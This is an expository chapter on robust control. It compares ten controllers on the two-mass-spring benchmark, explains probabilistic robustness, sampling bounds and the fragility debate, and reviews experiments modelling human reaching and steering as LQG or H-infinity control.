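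### Ten controllers for two masses and a spring

Stengel and Marrison (1992), in *Robustness of solutions to a benchmark control problem*, compared ten controllers that other researchers had designed for this plant. They drew 20,000 random plants for each of three tests, with every parameter uniformly distributed over its range:

- In the mildest test, only k varies, between 0.5 and 2.
- The next test also varies both masses, between 0.5 and 1.5.
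- The hardest test adds damping between 0 and 0.1, a loop gain between 0.9 and 1.1 times its nominal value, and an actuator lag between 0.001 and 0.4 seconds.

Each plant was checked for an unstable loop, a second mass still more than 0.1 units from its target after 15 seconds, and a peak force above 1 unit. The table gives the percentage of plants that failed each check. The last two columns are for the middle test.

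| Design | Unstable, k varies | Unstable, k and masses vary | Unstable, all six vary | Late | Too much force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: H-infinity, internal model | 0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 91.8 | 2.3 |
| B: loop transfer recovery | 2.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 96.9 | 4.3 |
| C: loop transfer recovery | 2.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 96.8 | 4.1 |
| D: H-infinity, shifted axis | 0 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 100 |
| H: H-infinity, internal model | 0 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 90.9 | 13.3 |
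| E: constrained optimization | 0 | 9.7 | 12.5 | 100 | 39.1 |
| A: loop transfer recovery | 16.0 | 15.9 | 16.5 | 96.2 | 15.9 |
| F: LQG with modified Riccati equations | 0 | 11.9 | 22.4 | 85.9 | 100 |
| G: game theory | 0 | 20.3 | 23.2 | 99.9 | 88.6 |
| J: H-infinity, internal model | 3.9 | 23.7 | 24.5 | 100 | 54.2 |

The design method does not predict the ranking well. H-infinity controllers come both first and last in the hardest test, and the three loop-transfer-recovery designs rank far apart. The designers' goals explain part of this. Designs G and J were meant for a different version of the problem, with a sinusoidal disturbance of known frequency, and they are the only two of the ten that cancel it completely. Design D is fast and rarely unstable, but its peak force on the nominal plant is 298 units, while the limit is 1.

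Gain and phase margins did not predict the results well either. Design F has a gain margin of 5.15 decibels (a factor of 1.81) and design B only 3.27 decibels (a factor of 1.46), yet in the hardest test F is unstable on 22 per cent of plants and B on 4 per cent. A gain margin covers only changes in the size of the Nyquist plot, but a change in mass or stiffness also alters its shape. Stengel and Marrison found that low masses made instability more likely for every design. At high frequencies the plant's gain is proportional to k/(m₁m₂), so halving both masses quadruples it.

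None of the designers had aimed at these criteria. The problem statement also left "settling time" ambiguous, and seven of the ten controllers miss the 15-second limit even on the nominal plant, so the high figures for late settling are weak evidence about robustness.

### The fraction of plants that fail

A worst-case test checks whether any plant in the set makes the loop unstable. With uncertain masses, all ten controllers would fail, so the test would not distinguish design D, which is unstable for 0.4 per cent of plants, from design J, which is unstable for 24 per cent. Probabilistic robustness instead measures the fraction of plants that make the loop unstable. In *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, Stengel and Ryan define the probability of instability as the chance that at least one closed-loop pole lies in the right half-plane, given a distribution for the plant's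 parameters.

For design C in the mildest test, one can find this probability by hand. Its transfer function is

K(s) = 0.599(s − 1.253)(s + 0.199)/(s² + 1.187s + 1.397), with u = Ky.

With both masses equal to 1, the closed loop has the characteristic polynomial

s⁶ + 1.187s⁵ + (1.397 + 2k)s⁴ + 2.373ks³ + 2.195ks² + 0.631ks + 0.149k.

Routh's criterion, a standard test on the coefficients, shows that the loop is stable only for k above 0.532. The unstable part of the range is therefore

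(0.532 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5) = 0.021,

the same 2.1 per cent that the simulation found. With six uncertain parameters the unstable region has a complicated shape, and random sampling is the practical way to measure it.

### LQG tuned on the failure rates

A designer can also use these probabilities to choose the controller. Marrison, in *Synthesis of Robust Controllers*, kept the LQG structure but adjusted its weights and noise covariances to minimize

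aP_I² + bP_u² + cP_T²,

where P_I, P_u and P_T are the probabilities of instability, excessive force and lateness when k and the masses vary. The search changed one design parameter at a time and kept a change only if it made a statistically significant difference. To get a starting point for the Kalman filter, Marrison simulated plants with varying parameters, recorded how far each departed from the nominal model's predictions, and treated these departures as disturbance noise. As in loop transfer recovery, the noise covariance stands partly for model error.

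Marrison produced four controllers with different weights a, b and c, and published their costs instead of their failure rates. The costs are enough to recover approximate rates for the two best:

| Design | Unstable | Too much force | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG, weighted towards low force | under 2% | under 2% | 65% |
| LQG, balanced weights | 6–7% | 6–7% | 42% |
| I, the best earlier low-force design | 1.3% | 2.3% | 92% |
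| D, the fastest earlier design | 0.4% | 100% | 0.4% |

The low-force LQG design is about as stable as design I and settles late much less often. The balanced LQG design is unstable more often than design I, so Marrison's slides overstate the results when they present the LQG designs as better than all ten earlier ones, apart from design D's settling time. Marrison and Stengel (1995), in *Stochastic robustness synthesis applied to a benchmark control problem*, say more modestly that the LQG designs "compare well with previous designs". The search was also imperfect, since the design tuned mainly for stability does worse on its own criterion than the low-force design does.

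The comparison is biased towards LQG, because Marrison tuned these LQG controllers on the same plants and criteria used to judge them. But it shows that the LQG structure does not itself cause the poor margins of some LQG designs, such as the one in Doyle's counterexample. A designer can avoid poor margins by testing candidate weights on plants that differ from the design model.

### How many random plants are enough

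Suppose that the true failure probability is p and that N random plants give an estimate p̂. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that p̂ is within ε of p, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, this gives N = 18,445, slightly fewer than the 20,000 that Stengel and Marrison used. N does not depend on how many parameters are uncertain. By contrast, Stengel and Ryan point out that a grid with ten values for each of ten parameters has 10 billion points.

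Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes more trials. If p is the probability of failure in one trial, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. Ray and Stengel tested a model of a twin-jet transport aircraft 10,000 times, and it never violated a flying-quality limit. If p were 0.00037, there would still be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing no violations, so their 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from 0 to 0.00037. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, they would need about 3.7 million trials without a failure.

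Randomized algorithms use the same reasoning to search for a controller. In *Statistical controller design for the linear benchmark problem*, Abdallah, Koltchinskii and colleagues (1999) drew 736 random controllers of a fixed form, discarded those that failed on the nominal plant, and tested the rest on 50,753 random plants. They drew 736 because that leaves only a 2.5 per cent chance (0.995⁷³⁶) that none is among the best 0.5 per cent. The tests have another 2.5 per cent chance of giving misleading results. So, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.5 per cent of the controllers in the search range beat the chosen one by more than 0.1 on a cost scale from 0 to 1.

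The best second-order controller found was unstable on 0.2 per cent of plants in the hardest test and late on 80 per cent. Design C, which has the same form, was unstable on 4.1 per cent and late on 87 per cent.

In the scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, the designer draws N random plants and finds the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over those N. In the version of the running example with an unknown drift δ, now uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the average cost rises with δ, so only the largest sampled δ affects the design. The probability that more than 5 per cent of all plants have a larger δ than any in the sample is 0.95^N, which is just below 1 per cent for N = 90. With 90 samples, the designer can therefore be 99 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of plants have a higher cost than the computed worst case. The gain is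 typically about 1.60, close to the 1.618 that protects against the whole range.

With d design variables, about (2/ε)(d + ln(1/β)) samples are enough to ensure, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a fraction ε of plants violate the bound. For 20 variables, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the formula gives 985 samples. It applies only if the design problem is convex, which is usually not the case for fixed-structure controllers.

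### The answer depends on the assumed distribution

The benchmark gives ranges for the parameters but no distributions. Stengel and Marrison assumed uniform distributions, and this choice affects the estimated probability of instability. Design C is unstable when the stiffness k is between 0.5 and 0.532, which is 2.1 per cent of plants if k is uniform between 0.5 and 2. An engineer could equally describe the spring by its compliance, 1/k, which has the same range. If the compliance is uniform, 8.1 per cent of plants are unstable, and if the logarithm of k is uniform, 4.5 per cent are. The benchmark gives no reason to prefer any of these three distributions.

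Like design C, the second-order controller from the randomized search is unstable for k below 0.532 when both masses equal 1 and there is no damping. A damping of 0.02 stabilizes it even at k = 0.5. Its failure rate of 0.2 per cent therefore depends on the spring nearly always having some damping, an assumption the original benchmark does not make.

Stengel and Ryan tested Doyle's counterexample with a random plant gain. For a low-gain LQG design, the probability of instability was 0.48 when the plant gain was Gaussian and 0.27 when it was uniform. For a high-gain design, the probabilities were 0.33 and 0.01. The high-gain design looks safer only because Stengel and Ryan scaled the spread of the plant gain to each loop's own stability limits, which are much narrower for the high-gain loop. With the wider Gaussian spread from the low-gain case, its probability of instability rose to 0.96.

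Worst-case results also depend on assumptions. Design C would pass the worst-case stability test if the lower limit on k were 0.55 instead of 0.5. Engineers can often justify a limit with a manufacturing tolerance, but they usually have to guess the shape of the distribution within it. Repeating the simulation with several plausible distributions takes little computing time and shows whether the guess affects the choice of controller.

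### The fragility dispute

In the tests so far, the plant varies but the controller is implemented exactly. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) gave examples of H2, H-infinity, ℓ1 and μ designs in which vanishingly small changes to the controller's coefficients make the loop unstable. They called such controllers fragile and noted that their gain and phase margins are usually extremely poor.

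One of their examples has the plant

P(s) = (s − 1)/((s − 2)(s + 1)),

and the design goal is to maximize the upper gain margin, the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. The plant is hard to control, because it has an unstable pole at 2 and a right-half-plane zero at 1. By the formula given earlier, the peak of |S| is at least 3 for every controller.

A simple family of controllers, K(s) = c(s + 1)/(s − p), shows how this goal leads to fragility. With u = −Ky and the loop gain multiplied by g, the closed-loop polynomial, apart from a stable factor, is

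s² + (gc − p − 2)s + 2p − gc.

The loop is stable when both coefficients are positive, that is, for

(p + 2)/c < g < 2p/c.

With p = 3,023 and c = 4,027, the loop stays stable for any gain from 0.75 to 1.50 times its nominal value. Lowering c to 3,028 raises the upper limit to 2.00, but it also raises the lower limit to 0.999, so a gain 0.1 per cent too low makes the loop unstable.

Keel and Bhattacharyya's controller was more complicated and reached an upper limit of 3.5, but its lower limit was 0.9992. Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, report that a numerical error had affected its coefficients. The corrected controller is only slightly better, with a lower limit of 0.9965, and it tolerates changes of only 0.14 per cent in its coefficients. Moreira and Basilio argue that the criterion is at fault. Minimizing the peak of |S|, which is also an H-infinity problem, gives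 almost exactly the controller with c = 4,027 above, and the resulting controller tolerates changes of 14 per cent.

Keel and Bhattacharyya also compared their optimal design with an arbitrary first-order controller, which was far less fragile. Moreira and Basilio point out that this controller is close to 12(s + 1)/(s − 7), the H-infinity optimum for tolerating additive model error, so the comparison was in effect between two optimal designs with different goals.

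Moreira and Basilio also object to Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure of fragility, which divides the length of the smallest destabilizing change in the coefficient vector by the length of the vector itself. In a μ design for a magnetic suspension, the coefficients range from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷. The smallest destabilizing change is almost entirely an 80 per cent change in the coefficient of about 1,500. Dividing its length by that of the whole vector gives 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ per cent. If every coefficient may change by the same percentage, the loop tolerates 6.6 per cent.

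The third disputed cause is the choice of weights. In another example, the weight on T has a zero at −0.1, which the optimization turns into a slow closed-loop pole. Moving the zero to −0.2 raises the change the design tolerates from 4.3 to 7.7 per cent.

Mäkilä argued in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) that the problem was well known, that the examples were badly chosen, and that a different criterion or a different implementation would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four points in the same exchange.

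The critics are right that H-infinity optimization does not produce fragile controllers in general, and most of the apparent fragility in the magnetic suspension example disappears under a better measure. The gain-margin example is still valid, because its controller is optimal for the stated goal but useless in practice. The goal leaves out an error that any real loop will have. An engineer who computes both gain limits and the phase margin would immediately see the problem.

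### How people respond to unpredictable pushes

Neuroscientists use LQG and H-infinity control as rival models of how the brain controls the body. *Reaching movements with robust or stochastic optimal control models* (Crevecoeur, 2019) simulates an arm reaching to a target under each controller. The H-infinity controller has higher gains than the LQG controller, so it moves the arm towards the target faster and corrects more strongly when something pushes the arm.

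Crevecoeur, Scott and Cluff (2019), in *Robust Control in Human Reaching Movements*, tested these predictions in two experiments. During some reaches, chosen unpredictably, a robot pushed the hand to the left or right with a force proportional to the hand's speed. After a single push, people moved faster and their rapid corrections grew stronger. These changes reduced the effect of later pushes in either direction, whereas someone who had simply learned to expect the last push would do worse if the next one came from the other side.

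Maurus, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *The nervous system tunes sensorimotor gains when reaching in variable mechanical environments*, tested whether the response depends on how variable the pushes are. Participants made 15-centimetre reaches in under 700 milliseconds while a robot applied a new random torque to the elbow every 25 milliseconds. The torques had a mean of zero and, in the first experiment, with 16 people, a standard deviation of 1 newton-metre. In the second experiment, with 28 people, the standard deviation was 1 newton-metre in one block and 2 in another. On some trials the robot instead applied a fixed test push of 1.5 newton-metres, so that the researchers could compare responses to identical pushes.

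People's peak speeds were higher under random torques, and the test pushes moved their hands less. Both effects were larger in the more variable block and mostly disappeared once the torques stopped. Stretched elbow muscles responded more strongly within 25 to 50 milliseconds, too soon for a deliberate reaction.

People also tensed opposing muscles at the same time, which stiffens the arm and could by itself explain why the hand moved less. To test this, a third experiment showed 26 people the cursor representing their hand jumping 4 centimetres sideways while the hand itself stayed on course. Stiffness cannot correct a purely visual error, yet people's corrective forces again grew with the variability of the torques, so the change must involve feedback as well as stiffness.

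These results fit neither model in its simplest form. An H-infinity controller with a fixed γ does not adjust to how much the disturbances vary, but people did. In LQG, stronger disturbances raise only the Kalman gain. That could explain the larger responses to cursor jumps, but not why people also moved faster on trials without a disturbance.

Risk-sensitive control predicts that the regulator gain varies continuously with the noise variance. In the running example with θ = 0.1, the gain rises from 1.05 to 1.29 when the variance rises from 1 to 4, the same fourfold difference as between the two blocks. An H-infinity model in which people lower γ as the environment becomes less predictable would also fit, but it is hard to refute because γ can be adjusted freely.

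*Co-contraction embodies uncertainty* offers another account, in which people stiffen their muscles in advance because they have estimated the mean and variance of the coming disturbances, and notes that H-infinity control does not predict this stiffening. *Optimism persists when walking in unpredictable environments* reports that walkers given random sideways pushes resisted pushes from both sides. They also kept trying to predict the next push, even though this was impossible and the attempts caused errors on some trials.

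How well a person can model the task may also matter. In *Different Control Strategies Drive Interlimb Differences in Performance and Adaptation*, Córdova Bulens and colleagues compared people's two arms in a force field. When the field was consistent, the non-dominant arm moved faster and pushed harder than the dominant one, and made similar errors despite having a less accurate internal model of the force. This would be expected if it relied more on high gains. When the field was random, neither arm could learn it, and both increased their speed equally. In Ueyama's (2014) simulations, reported in *Mini-max feedback control as a computational theory of sensorimotor control*, a minimax controller outperformed a stochastic one when the dynamics were uncertain, though this shows only that the strategy would work.

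In the newest test, reported in *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances* (Liu, Cooke and colleagues, 2026), 24 people sat on a moving platform and tried to keep a vehicle on a simulated road while a sum of nine sinusoids pushed them sideways. The vehicle was 8.4 centimetres wide, and the road was 12, 15 or 20 centimetres wide. Drivers stayed on the road 76, 85 and 94 per cent of the time, respectively. The strength of their corrections barely changed with road width, and the timing shifted only slightly. Liu and colleagues argue that an efficient controller would correct less strongly on a wide road, so the nearly constant strength suggests a controller that puts robustness first.

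The inference is weak, because road width affects the penalty for an error, and the designer sets that penalty in both methods. An H-infinity designer would also weight small errors less on a wide road and get lower gains. Constant gains could equally mean that drivers kept a habit from one road to the next or tried to stay in the middle of the lane whatever its width. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that the timing shift may come from the drivers' state estimates. In their earlier LQG model of steering, changing the Kalman gain altered only the timing of the corrections, while changing the control gain altered both timing and strength.
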